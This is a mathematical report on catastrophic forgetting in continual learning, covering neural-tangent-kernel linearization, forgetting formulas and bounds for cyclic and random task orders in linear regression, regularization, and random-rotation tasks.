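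The proof is by induction over the tasks. On each task, the objective is a quadratic function of the weights with a single minimum, which has a closed form. Because the tangent features never change, the same calculation works on the next task. Unrolling the recursion shows that the final network is the initial one plus one correction per task. The same theorem covers orthogonal gradient descent, a method designed to prevent forgetting, with projected tangent features in place of the ordinary ones.

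The penalty is needed because $K_{tt}$ may not be invertible. Bennani and colleagues knew of no general guarantee that it is, though it is invertible for the overparameterized two-layer ReLU networks in earlier work. Adding $\lambda I$ makes the matrix invertible in every case, but the model then fits the new task imperfectly. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the formula approaches the smallest step that fits the new task exactly.

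The theorem also gives the distance the weights move. Without the penalty, the squared distance moved on task $t$ is $r^\top K_{tt}^{-1}r$, where $r$ is the residual. The weights move further when the residual is larger, or when it lies along an eigenvector of $K_{tt}$ with a small eigenvalue.

Bennani and colleagues assume the linear approximation without proving that it holds for a real network across all tasks. Their theorem is exact for the linearized model, but it applies to a real network only while the network's tangent features stay fixed.

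### How a new task changes old answers

The recursion contains an explicit formula for forgetting. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, derive it for a network that has finished task A, with weights $\theta_A$, and moves on to task B. Let $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ hold the tangent features of the two tasks' inputs, and let $r_B=f(X_B;\theta_A)-y_B$ be the network's error on task B before it trains on it. (This is the residual above with its sign reversed.) After a weight change $\delta$ the error on B is $r_B+\Phi_B\delta$, so training minimizes

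$$\tfrac12\lVert \Phi_B\delta+r_B\rVert^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $(\Phi_B^\top\Phi_B+\lambda I)\,\delta=-\Phi_B^\top r_B$. The matrix on the left has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it far too large to invert for most networks. An algebraic identity replaces it with one that has a row and a column for every output on task B:

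$$\delta=-\Phi_B^\top\,(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,r_B .$$

The outputs on task A change by $\Phi_A\delta$. Since $\Phi_A\Phi_B^\top$ is the table of kernel values between A's inputs and B's inputs, the cross-task kernel $K_{AB}$, the change in the old predictions is

$$\Delta f_A=-K_{AB}\,(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,r_B .$$

When $\lambda=0$ and $K_{BB}$ has no inverse, the pseudo-inverse takes its place.

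We can check the formula on the two-weight example from the beginning of the report, where the input was $(1,0)$ for task A and $(1,1)$ for task B. The cross-task kernel is the inner product of these inputs, 1, and the kernel of task B is $1^2+1^2=2$. After training on task A, the model predicted 1 on task B's input instead of the correct 0, so $r_B=1$. The formula gives $\Delta f_A=-1\times\tfrac12\times1=-0.5$, which matches the drop in the output on task A from 1 to 0.5.

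Each of the three factors can reduce forgetting on its own:

- **The error $r_B$** measures how much the network still has to learn. A new task that the network already solves causes no forgetting, however much it overlaps with the old one.
- **The inverse $(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1}$** converts errors into the size of the weight change. Where B's tangent features are small, the weights have to move a long way to correct a given error. The inverse also prevents double counting. If task B contains the example $(1,1)$ twice, the change on task A is still $-0.5$.
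- **The cross-task kernel $K_{AB}$** converts corrections on B's inputs into changes on A's inputs. If every tangent feature vector from one task is orthogonal to every one from the other, it is zero and the old answers stay where they were.

A positive $\lambda$ reduces forgetting by reducing learning. With $\lambda=2$ in the example, the output on task A falls only to 0.75, but the output on task B stops at 0.5 instead of reaching 0.

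Over a longer sequence, the changes from successive tasks add up, and each new task's error depends on what the earlier tasks did. They can also cancel. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, measure forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the old predictions, and they note that this can be zero even when every single task moved the predictions, because a later task may restore what an earlier one disturbed. (They go on to factor the cross-task kernel into an "overlap matrix" that records the angles between tasks.)

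If the network fitted task A exactly, the squared change in its predictions on A's training data equals its loss on that data, so this measure agrees with the average loss used in linear regression theory. The same formula works for any input, so putting held-out examples of task A into $\Phi_A$ gives the change in the network's predictions on those examples.

The formula can predict forgetting before training on task B, because every term uses the weights from the end of task A. But it needs task A's inputs, which a continual learner may no longer have. Hidekel and Raviv tested it on small networks trained on split versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. They linearize around $\theta_A$ rather than the initial weights, so the formula can still hold for a network that learned features on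 task A, provided its features don't change during task B. The formula is exact when the trainable part of the model is linear, as when only the last layer of a pretrained network is trained.

### Which theorems carry over

Evron and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "any" linear regression result applies to networks in the kernel regime. This is correct for results that hold for every data matrix, because a network's tangent features form a data matrix.

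The newest of these guarantees is in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*. If the tasks are jointly realizable and arrive in random order, with repeats, the expected forgetting after $k$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{10\,R^2\,\lVert w^\star\rVert^2}{k}.$$

Here forgetting is the average of half the squared loss over the tasks seen. For a linearized network, $R^2$ is the largest eigenvalue among the tasks' kernels. The squared length of the offline solution is $\tilde y^\top K^{-1}\tilde y$, where $K$ is the kernel on all tasks' inputs together and $\tilde y$ lists the labels minus the initial outputs. One can compute both quantities from the initial network and the data.

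Some guarantees for linear regression remain valid for a wide network but become useless because they contain the dimension $d$, which is now the number of parameters. For tasks in random order, Evron and colleagues' 2022 bound on forgetting after $k$ rounds is $9(d-\bar r)/k$, where $\bar r$ is the average rank of the tasks' data matrices, at most the number of examples in a task. They scale the problem so that forgetting can never exceed 1, so the bound is only informative when it is below 1. With $d=785{,}000$ and ten tasks of 1,000 examples each, that takes about seven million rounds.

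Part of this loss comes from using $p$ for $d$, which overstates the relevant dimension. The weights move only along the tangent features of the training examples, which here span at most 10,000 dimensions, and the theorem applies within that smaller space. The bound then drops below 1 after 81,000 rounds, which is still more than 8,000 visits to each task. In 2025, Evron and colleagues proved a rate of $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$ that does not depend on the dimension, an improvement that matters a good deal for wide networks. The newer bound of order $1/k$ becomes informative after 20 rounds on the same scale.

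The claim that any result about linear regression carries over to a wide network is too strong for worst-case results. To show that forgetting can be nearly total, Evron and colleagues construct a sequence of tasks in which neighbouring tasks are almost alike but most tasks are nearly orthogonal to the final one. They can choose every entry of every data matrix. In a network, we could choose only the inputs, which the network would turn into tangent features, so the same construction may not be possible.

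For some networks, no choice of inputs gives the tangent features needed for the worst case of the linear theorem. One example is the one-hidden-layer network from the previous section, with ReLU activation and a single number as input. A positive input activates only the units with positive weights, and a negative input activates only the others. The tangent features of any two positive inputs are therefore parallel, and those of a positive and a negative input are orthogonal, with no angle in between possible at any width. From each task, the network can learn only one slope for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, and it stores the two slopes in different units. If the tasks are jointly realizable, it learns them in any order without forgetting, whereas the linear theorem allows nearly total forgetting.

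Richer networks with longer inputs can produce many more angles, and some may come close to the linear worst case. Proving that they do requires actual inputs whose tangent features have the required geometry. Until someone finds such inputs, a linear lower bound shows that no better guarantee holds for all data matrices, but not that wide networks forget that much.

Theorems that assume a particular input distribution need a separate check, because tangent features do not look like random draws. All 785,000 features of an image are functions of the same 784 pixels. If the features were independent and normally distributed, as Lin and colleagues assume, the kernel's eigenvalues would be nearly equal when there are far more features than examples. The participation ratio, which is roughly the number of eigenvalues that make up most of the total, would then be close to 500 for a kernel with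 500 eigenvalues. Hidekel and Raviv measured a ratio of 16.5 for a kernel of that size, computed on 50 MNIST digits with ten outputs each.

Randomly rotated inputs raise the same difficulty. Two images whose pixels have been rotated at random are nearly orthogonal, but their tangent features are not. In a wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the cosine between the tangent features is about 0.16, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so the hidden activity of any two images overlaps. If the tangent features were themselves randomly rotated, the cosine would typically be about 0.001 in 785,000 dimensions. The entries of the cross-task kernel are inner products of tangent features, so a theorem that treats these products as negligible could badly underestimate forgetting in a network.

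One way around the problem is to prove the result for the kernel itself. Karakida and Akaho use a method from statistical physics to calculate the average test error after a sequence of tasks, for any set of kernel eigenvalues. They compare the results with networks of 4,000 units per layer over 50 training runs. Their calculation assumes that the inputs of every task come from the same distribution and only the function to be learned changes. It therefore doesn't cover the pedestrian detector, where the scenery changes and the task stays the same.

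Theorems about linear classifiers also take more care to carry over to a wide network than theorems about regression. Long training with the cross-entropy loss takes a network out of the lazy regime unless a penalty or something similar limits the growth of its weights, but some of these theorems assume a vanishingly weak penalty.

### Are a wide network's tasks jointly realizable?

All the guarantees above assume joint realizability, which Evron and colleagues call reasonable for wide networks. Levinstein and colleagues defend the assumption similarly, arguing that highly overparameterized networks can usually reach a very low training loss. They also note that it excludes collections of tasks that contradict each other.

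Joint realizability holds if the kernel matrix $K$, computed over the training inputs of all tasks together, has only positive eigenvalues. The linearized network can then fit any labels, so no assumption about how the tasks are related is needed. The smallest weight change that fits the labels is $\Phi^\top K^{-1}\tilde y$, where $\Phi$ stacks the tangent features of all the tasks.

The condition must hold for all tasks at once, which is harder than meeting it for a single task. The kernel cannot have more positive eigenvalues than the network has parameters. In the Permuted MNIST experiments of Bennani and colleagues, where each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way, the network had about twice as many parameters as one task had examples. That is enough for one task, but there were 15, so at least 13 in every 15 eigenvalues of the joint kernel had to be zero. The tasks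 could still have been jointly realizable if their labels happened to be compatible, but the size of the network did not guarantee it. In their bird-classification benchmark, the network had more than 1,000 parameters per example in each of ten tasks, so it had many more parameters than there were examples in all ten combined.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee that a network can fit its training data. A ReLU network with a single number as input and no constant terms always gives the input 2 twice the output it gives the input 1. It therefore cannot fit the labels 1 and 3 on those inputs, however many hidden units it has. Adding a constant term to each unit would let it fit both labels, because the tangent features of the two inputs would no longer be parallel.

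Even when the tasks are jointly realizable, the bound on forgetting is proportional to the squared length of the offline solution, which can be large. Suppose tasks A and B each have one example, whose tangent features have length 1 and a cosine of 0.99 between them, and that the network must output 1 on A and 0 on B. The joint kernel has positive eigenvalues, so a perfect solution exists. But because the tangent features are nearly parallel, producing such different outputs takes a large change in the weights. The squared length of the offline solution is $1/(1-0.99^2)$, about 50, so the bound is about 50 times what it would be if the tangent features were orthogonal, when the squared length would be 1.

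Forgetting is severe in this example, even though the tasks are jointly realizable. After training from zero on A and then on B, the output on A is 0.02 instead of 1. Each further pass through the two tasks multiplies the error on A by $0.99^2$, so it takes 115 passes to bring the error below 0.1.

Widening the network does not help here, because its kernel converges to a fixed limit. The cosine between the two tangent features therefore converges to a value that depends on the inputs and the architecture. Adding tasks cannot shorten the shortest solution, since a weight change that fits ten tasks also fits the first nine. Evron and colleagues assume a solution of length at most 1, which fixes the units of the problem. For a particular network and set of tasks, the length has to be computed.

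The length of the offline solution also limits how far the weights move. Evron and colleagues show that training on a new task never takes the weights further from the offline solution. So however many tasks follow, the linearized network's weights never move further from their starting point than twice the length of that solution. A shorter solution therefore helps keep the lazy approximation accurate and tightens the bound on forgetting.

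Contradictory labels break the assumption. If task A requires the output 1 on some input and task B requires 0 on the same input, no weights satisfy both, at any width. The joint kernel has two identical rows, so one of its eigenvalues is zero. In the drift formula, $K_{AB}$ equals $K_{BB}$, so the two cancel and training on B changes the output from 1 to 0. Repeating the tasks makes the output switch between 1 and 0 forever, and the guarantee that forgetting shrinks like $1/k$ no longer applies.

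This happens whenever the correct answer to a question changes over time, or whenever labels are noisy and an input appears twice. Levinstein and colleagues observe that theories that allow noisy labels almost always restrict the inputs instead, assuming either independent, identically distributed features or tasks whose data vary along the same set of directions. There is no particular reason to expect tangent features to satisfy either condition.

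Some contradictions disappear if the network has more outputs. Suppose one task is to label whether a picture contains a dog, and another is to label whether it was taken outdoors. A single output unit would need two different values for any picture whose labels differ. With a separate output for each task, the two labels belong to different rows of $\Phi$, and at infinite width those rows are orthogonal.

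## How much can a linear model forget in the worst case?

A linear model trained on jointly realizable tasks can forget almost everything if an adversary chooses both the tasks and their order. If the tasks repeat in a cycle or arrive at random, forgetting shrinks to zero for any such tasks. Evron and colleagues proved both results in 2022, and later papers have tightened the bounds on how fast forgetting shrinks. The proofs all use a geometric description of how training changes the weights.

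### Each task projects the error

Call the current weights minus the offline solution the error, $e_t=w_t-w^\star$. Training on a task moves the weights to the nearest perfect fit, $w_t=w_{t-1}+X_t^+(y_t-X_tw_{t-1})$. The offline solution fits every task, so $y_t=X_tw^\star$. Substituting this and subtracting $w^\star$ from both sides gives

$$e_t=(I-X_t^+X_t)\,e_{t-1}=P_t\,e_{t-1}.$$

The matrix $P_t$ is an orthogonal projection. It deletes the part of the error that lies in the span of the task's inputs and keeps the part orthogonal to all of them. Changing the weights in those orthogonal directions does not change any output on the task, so the task leaves them free. Since the weights start at zero, the error after $k$ rounds is

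$$e_k=-P_k\cdots P_2P_1\,w^\star .$$

The loss on an earlier task $t$ is $\lVert X_te_k\rVert^2$, and forgetting is the average of these losses. Evron and colleagues fix the units so that no $X_t$ lengthens a vector and $w^\star$ has length at most 1, which keeps forgetting between 0 and 1. For given projections, the loss is largest when $X_t$ preserves the length of every vector in the span of its inputs. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

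$$\lVert X_te_k\rVert^2=\lVert e_k\rVert^2-\lVert P_te_k\rVert^2 .$$

The loss on an old task therefore equals how much training on it again would reduce the squared length of the error. This squared length starts at 1 or less and never grows, so its reductions over all of training add up to at most 1. Most upper bounds on forgetting use this limit.

### Two tasks and the angle between them

Suppose task 1 has the single input $(1,0)$ with correct output 1, and task 2 has the single input $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, at angle $\theta$ to the first, with correct output $\cos\theta+\sin\theta$. The weights $(1,1)$ fit both tasks.

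The error starts at $(-1,-1)$. Training on task 1 deletes its first component and leaves $(0,-1)$. Task 2 leaves only the direction $u=(-\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$ free, so training on it keeps the component of the error along $u$:

$$e_2=-\cos\theta\;u=(\sin\theta\cos\theta,\,-\cos^2\theta).$$

The first component is the model's error on task 1, so the loss there is $\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta$. At 45° the model outputs 1.5 instead of 1, and the loss is 0.25. At 10° the loss is 0.03.

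If training keeps alternating between the two tasks, each further round multiplies the length of the error by $\cos\theta$. After $k$ rounds, ending on task 2, the loss on task 1 is

$$(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\,\sin^2\theta .$$

| Angle between the inputs | Loss on task 1 after 1 pass | After 10 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.000001 | below $10^{-60}$ |
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.00007 |
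| 1° | 0.00030 | 0.00030 | 0.00029 |

The angle that causes the most forgetting gets smaller as training continues. The factor $\sin^2\theta$ is the share of the remaining error that affects task 1, and it increases with the angle. The factor $(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}$ is the amount of error that remains, and it decreases with the angle, more steeply as $k$ grows. Their product is largest when $\sin^2\theta=1/k$, which means 45° after one pass ($k=2$), about 13° after ten ($k=20$) and about 4° after a hundred ($k=200$). The largest possible loss on task 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.019 to 0.0018, roughly as $1/(ek)$.

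Tasks with many examples have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in the span of one task's inputs and a direction in the span of the other's. Each later one is the smallest such angle among directions orthogonal to those already chosen. Evron and colleagues proved that for two alternating tasks, forgetting is at most half the largest value of $(\cos^2\theta_i)^{k-1}\sin^2\theta_i$ over the nonzero principal angles $\theta_i$. The half appears because the task just learned has zero loss. The worst-case forgetting over all pairs of tasks is therefore about $1/(2ek)$.

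### Forgetting can vanish long before the weights converge

In the 1° example, the loss on task 1 is below 0.0003 after 100 passes, but the weights are only $(1.02, 0.03)$. Their distance from the offline solution $(1,1)$ is 0.97, down from 1 after the first round. At 0.1° the weights would take about a hundred times as many passes to cover the same distance, so no guarantee on the speed of convergence to the offline solution can hold for all tasks.

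Forgetting does have such a guarantee, because a small angle slows convergence but also keeps the remaining error in the weights from causing much forgetting. The weights that fit each task perfectly form a line in weight space. The two lines cross at $(1,1)$, at an angle of only 1° because the inputs are nearly parallel. A point far along one line is therefore still close to the other, so weights that fit one task perfectly also nearly fit the other.

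The error's path is a case of alternating projections and of the Kaczmarz method, which Stefan Kaczmarz proposed in 1937 for solving a system of linear equations one equation at a time. Tasks with several examples correspond to a later version that solves a block of equations at each step. Earlier researchers in both fields mostly bounded the distance to the solution, and those bounds depend on the angles or on a similar property of the data. Evron and colleagues instead bounded the loss on the old tasks and obtained rates that hold for all data.

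However, a small loss on the old examples does not guarantee a small loss on other inputs. In the 1° example, the model outputs 0.03 on the input $(0,1)$, while the offline solution outputs 1. The model will do badly on inputs in that direction despite having almost no forgetting by this measure.

### When forgetting is zero, and when it is nearly total

Evron and colleagues showed that a model trained once on each of two jointly realizable tasks is guaranteed to forget nothing, whatever the labels, if and only if every principal angle between the tasks' input spans is 0° or 90°. This condition holds when one task's inputs lie in the span of the other's, regardless of which task comes first. If task 1 has the larger span, a model that has learned it already solves task 2 and does not change. If task 2 has the larger span, learning it also determines the correct outputs on task 1. If any angle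 lies strictly between 0° and 90°, some labels cause forgetting, though others may not.

With many tasks, an adversary can make forgetting nearly total by changing the task a little at a time. Suppose task 1 is the same as before and twenty single-example tasks follow it, each with its input turned 4.5° clockwise from the previous one. The weights $(1,1)$ fit every task. The last input, $(0,-1)$, is at 90° to the first. Training on each new task turns the error in the weights by 4.5° and shortens it by only 0.3%. After all twenty, the error is $(-0.94,0)$, and the model outputs 0.06 on task 1 instead of 1.

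If the model had trained on the last task right after task 1, it would have forgotten nothing, because the two inputs are orthogonal. It would have reached $(1,1)$ in two rounds. The intermediate tasks move the error, almost undiminished, from a direction where it does not affect task 1 to one where it does.

The average over all rounds is also high if most rounds resemble the first. If the model trains on 80 copies of task 1 before the twenty turned tasks, forgetting after all 100 rounds is 0.79. With 9,800 copies followed by 200 tasks that each turn by 0.45°, it is 0.98. Evron and colleagues used the same approach in their general construction to prove that worst-case forgetting after $k$ tasks is at least $1 - c/\sqrt k$ for some constant $c$.

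Forgetting gets close to 1 only when the labels are such that fitting task 1 removes almost none of the error. The untrained model, with all weights at zero, must therefore already be almost right on task 1, so in this extreme case the model mostly loses an ability it had before training. With the offline solution $(1,1)$, the model does lose something it learned, but fitting task 1 uses up half of the squared length of $w^\star$, so forgetting can reach only about one half in Evron and colleagues' units.

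### Tasks that repeat in a fixed cycle

Tasks can recur in a fixed order, as when a pedestrian detector trains on morning, noon, evening and night in turn, or an online shop goes through the same holidays every year. Evron and colleagues analysed $T\ge 3$ tasks that repeat in the same order for $k$ rounds, or $n=k/T$ full passes, with more passes than tasks. They proved that the worst-case forgetting is at most $T^2/\sqrt k$ in any dimension, and also at most $(d-r_{\max})T^2/(2k)$, where $d$ is the dimension and $r_{\max}$ is the largest rank of any task's data matrix. They also proved that it is at least $T^2/(24ek)$.

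The proof bounds the loss using $\Delta$, the amount by which one more full pass would reduce the squared length of the error. The projections in that pass move the error in steps whose squared lengths add up to at most $\Delta$. After the first $m$ steps the error lies in the free directions of task $m$. Those steps move it a distance of at most $\sqrt{m\Delta}$, so the loss on task $m$ before the pass was at most $m\Delta$. The most recently learned task has no loss, so the average loss over the tasks is at most $\frac{T-1}{2}\Delta$. The rest of the proof shows that $\Delta$ is small after many passes.

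The reductions over all passes add up to at most 1, so they are small on average, but the reduction in one particular late pass could still be large. Evron and colleagues' $d$-dependent bound uses only the fact that a full pass never lengthens the error. Jeong, Kong and colleagues show in *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Cyclic Forgetting* that this fact alone is not enough to remove $d$ from the bound. An operation that never lengthens a vector could move the error through $d$ directions without shortening it, then shorten it sharply at the end of each circuit, so that the reduction after $n$ passes is of order $d/n$.

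Products of a few projections cannot behave like this, because a projection that turns the error also shortens it. Jeong and colleagues (2023) worked out how closely a product of $T$ projections can approximate a rotation. They found that the values $v^*Mv$, taken over all such products $M$ and all complex unit vectors $v$, fill a region of the complex plane bounded by a curve called a sinusoidal spiral. A known theorem then uses the shape of this region to bound how much one more pass can change the error. The resulting bound on forgetting is of order $T^2/n$, which is $T^3/k$ in rounds. It does not depend on $d$, and it improves on $T^2/\sqrt k$ throughout the range that Evron and colleagues' theorem covers. It still exceeds the lower bound, $T^2/k$, by a factor of $T$.

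Forgetting can fall slowly when a model cycles through many tasks, each similar to the next. For example, 128 single-example tasks in two dimensions could have inputs spread evenly over a half-turn, so that neighbours are 1.4° apart. Each round of the cycle then turns the error by 1.4° and hardly shortens it. If the error has length 1 after the first task is fitted, forgetting is still 0.23 after ten passes, or 1,280 rounds. If the same tasks arrive in random order, the average squared length of the error halves in each round and is below one millionth after 20 rounds. Evron and colleagues plotted forgetting for an adversarial collection of 128 tasks in two dimensions, and random order did better than the cycle there too.

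The worst case says little about tasks that barely overlap. For tasks with one example each, Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, proved a bound that depends on the angles between the inputs. Converted to average loss after $k$ rounds, and with inputs of length at most 1, it gives

$$F(k)\le\frac{(r-1)\,\sum_{i<j}\cos^2\theta_{ij}}{k}$$

at the end of a pass, where $r$ is the rank of all the inputs together and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between inputs $i$ and $j$. If the inputs are all orthogonal, the sum is zero. If they are all parallel, $r$ is 1. In both cases the formula correctly gives no forgetting after a single pass. For 100 linearly independent inputs with a cosine of 0.1 between every pair, the bound is about $4{,}900/k$. If all the cosines were close to 1, it would be about $490{,}000/k$, which is the $T^3/k$ rate again.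 A sharper version of their bound also depends on the order of the tasks.

Yu and Diakonikolas use this to explain why the cyclic method often beats the random one in image reconstruction, where the equations are only weakly correlated. With ten orthogonal tasks, one pass through the cycle learns all ten, while ten random draws miss about 35% of them on average. The missed tasks count toward the loss over all tasks but not toward forgetting, since the model never saw them.

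### Tasks in random order

Suppose each round draws a task uniformly at random, and let $D_t$ be the expected squared length of the error after $t$ rounds. In the worst case described above, the expected loss on a randomly drawn task at that point is exactly $D_t-D_{t+1}$. These losses add up to at most 1 over all rounds, so their average over $k$ rounds is at most $1/k$. Dereziński and Dong (2026) use this budget argument in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* to bound the loss of the average of all the weights visited during training.

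Continual learners normally use the final weights, and the final loss could be worse than the average. The expected loss can even rise from one round to the next. Suppose there are 99 copies of task 1 and one task at 45° to it, and the initial error affects only the 45° task. The expected loss is then 0.005 before training and 0.0074 after one round, because there is a 1% chance of training on the 45° task, which introduces errors on the other 99.

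Evron and colleagues' 2022 bound for the final weights, $9(d-\bar r)/k$ with $\bar r$ the average rank of the tasks, grows with the dimension $d$. It took several more papers to remove this dependence. The key step was a reduction that Evron and colleagues published in 2025. For each task, consider half the squared distance from the current weights to the nearest perfect fit. The gradient of this function points away from that fit, and its length equals the distance. A gradient step of size 1 therefore lands on the nearest perfect fit, which is also where training to convergence ends. Training on a whole task then amounts to one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method that uses a random part of the data for each step.

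Earlier guarantees for the final weights of SGD required step sizes smaller than 1. Evron and colleagues extended the analysis to a step size of 1 and obtained a rate of $1/\sqrt[4]k$. They also proved rates of $\sqrt{d-\bar r}/k$ and $\sqrt{T\bar r}/k$, which are better when the dimension or the number of tasks is small. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) improved the general rate to $1/\sqrt k$. Dereziński and Dong reached $1/k^{3/4}$ in April 2026 and showed that their method could not improve the rate much further. In June they reached $1/k$, as they recount in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026).

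| Result | Forgetting after $k$ random rounds, up to a constant | Rounds for the rate to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | $1/k^{1/4}$ | 100,000,000 |
| *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, 2025 | $1/k^{1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 | $1/k^{3/4}$ | about 460 |
| Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 | $1/k$ | 100 |

Two AI models found the proof of the $1/k$ rate. Dereziński and Dong first gave the problem to each model separately. After 93 minutes, ChatGPT answered that the question appeared to be open. Gemini answered that the rate held, but justified this with a theorem that was not in the paper it cited. But Gemini had also restated the problem as a bound on a certain matrix operation, and when Dereziński and Dong passed this idea to ChatGPT, it proved the bound.

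The proof uses the fact that every round draws its task independently, so the error after $t$ rounds has the same distribution as the error after $t+1$ rounds with any one of them deleted. The expected loss $D_t-D_{t+1}$ therefore equals the average effect of deleting one round, over all $t+1$ choices. Deleting a round has a large effect only if that round removed a lot of error, and the total amount of error to remove is limited. ChatGPT proved that the $t+1$ effects add up to at most 3, however large $t$ is, so the expected loss is at most $3/(t+1)$.

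In October 2026, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* gave a simpler proof of the same rate. It also extended the method to other problems, including linear classification with very weak regularization when a single classifier can separate the categories in every task. For that problem, the bound on forgetting is of order $\log^2 k/k$, slightly weaker than for regression.

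The $1/k$ bound on forgetting is tight up to a constant factor. Two tasks at the worst angle for $k$ rounds cause forgetting of this order, and adding copies of these two tasks extends the example to any even number of tasks.

All of these random-order results let tasks repeat. In 2025, Evron and colleagues proved that if the model instead sees each of $T$ tasks exactly once, in random order, forgetting is at most of order $1/\sqrt[4]T$ or $(d-\bar r)/T$, whichever is smaller. This was the first proof that random order is enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting over a long sequence without repeating tasks. For example, the 100 rounds of the slowly turning sequence cause forgetting of 0.79 in the adversary's order. If we shuffle them, the final task, which is orthogonal to task 1, has a copy of task 1 directly before or after it in 96% of shuffles, and training on the two in succession removes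 the error entirely.

### Fitting each task less than fully

Practitioners often reduce forgetting by stopping training early or by penalizing movement away from the previous weights. In the linear model, both make the weights move less on each task. For a task with one input of length 1, adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_{t-1}\rVert^2$ to half the squared loss leaves a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the model's error on that task, while full training leaves none. Stopping after $N$ gradient steps of size $\gamma$ leaves a fraction $(1-\gamma)^N$.

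Suppose the model in the two-task example at 45° fits task 1 fully and then trains on task 2 with $\lambda=1$. The loss on task 1 is 0.06 instead of 0.25, but the loss on task 2 is 0.125 instead of zero. The average loss falls from 0.125 to 0.094.

Levinstein and colleagues analysed both forms of regularization for jointly realizable tasks in random order. A well-chosen constant penalty gives forgetting of order $\log k/k$, and a penalty that grows over the sequence gives $1/k$. Reducing the number of gradient steps from task to task has the same effect as a growing penalty. A growing penalty helps because fewer rounds remain to correct a disturbance from a later task. The 2026 proofs show that full training also achieves $1/k$, so in random order a penalty schedule can improve the worst-case guarantee by at most a constant factor. The advantage seemed larger when the paper appeared in 2025,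 because the best rate then known for full training was $1/\sqrt[4]k$.

Regularization still improves the rate when tasks repeat in a cycle. Cai and Diakonikolas (2024), in *Last Iterate Convergence of Incremental Methods and Applications in Continual Learning*, studied cyclic training with a penalty on each task. For jointly realizable tasks, their guarantee implies that forgetting is at most of order $T/k$, up to logarithmic factors. With full training, worst-case forgetting is at least of order $T^2/k$, so for 100 tasks the penalty reduces it by a factor of up to about 100.

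The drawback is that the model learns each task slowly. In the version of the method that takes one gradient step per task, the steps must be no larger than about $1/T$. With 100 tasks of one unit-length input each, a visit to a task then corrects only about 1% of the model's error on it. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the tasks come back many times, because a model that sees each task once would learn little, even though it would also forget little.

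Cai and Diakonikolas do not assume that the tasks are jointly realizable, so labels can contradict each other. They measure excess forgetting, which is the average loss minus the lowest average loss that any single setting of the weights could achieve. If one task requires the output 1 on an input and another requires 0, training fully on each task in turn keeps the average loss over the two tasks at 0.5. With a penalty of $\lambda=9$ and an input of length 1, each visit corrects a tenth of the error, and the output eventually alternates between 0.53 and 0.47. The average loss is then 0.251, close to the minimum of 0.25, which a constant output of 0.5 achieves.

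## How do task similarity and model size affect forgetting in linear models?

In linear models with randomly generated data, forgetting usually shrinks as the number of parameters grows beyond the number of examples. Similar tasks can cause the least forgetting or the most, depending on whether their inputs or their correct answers are alike. The previous section's bounds hold even for tasks chosen by an adversary, while the results below are mostly averages over random tasks, which are closer to what a practitioner would meet.

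### A second task that is a random rotation of the first

*Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2023) studies a regression problem that imitates image data, where a few underlying factors determine the answer but the model sees thousands of noisy pixels. Each example has $d$ hidden numbers $z$, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the correct output is $y=z\cdot\theta$ for a fixed $\theta$. The model sees only the $p$ measurements $x=Wz+u$, where the matrix $W$ spreads the hidden numbers over the measurements and $u$ is random noise. The second task keeps the same answers but applies one random rotation to every input, which is a mathematically convenient version of the pixel shuffling in permuted MNIST.

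Training on $n$ examples can only change the weights within the $n$ directions that the inputs span. After a random rotation, those directions contain on average a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of any given vector. If $p$ is much larger than $n$, training on the second task therefore barely changes the weights along the directions that the first task uses.

Goldfarb and Hand measure forgetting by the increase in expected test error on the first task. They prove that, with high probability, this increase is at most

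$$\Big(66\sqrt{n/p}+\frac{12}{p\gamma}\Big)\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the signal in the measurements and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the test error of an untrained model. The theorem requires $n\ge d$ and $p\ge 17n$, and also $p\ge 1/\gamma$. The constant 66 is large, so the bound falls below the untrained model's error only with more than about 4,400 parameters per example. In their simulation, with 20 hidden numbers and 100 examples, forgetting fell steadily as $p$ grew to 2,000. The bound at that size is still almost 15 times the untrained model's error. The theorem therefore establishes the trend, but it greatly overestimates the amount of forgetting.

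A small increase in error means little if the model never learned the first task. Goldfarb and Hand therefore bounded the test error itself in their 2025 paper, showing that the error on the first task after training on both is at most $\big(72\sqrt{d/n}+96\sqrt{n/p}\big)\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The model thus learns the first task well, and still performs well on it after the second, if the examples far outnumber the hidden factors and the parameters far outnumber the examples. The constants are again large, so the first term in the parentheses is below 1 only with more than 5,184 examples per hidden factor. The extension is purely mathematical and adds no experiments on networks.

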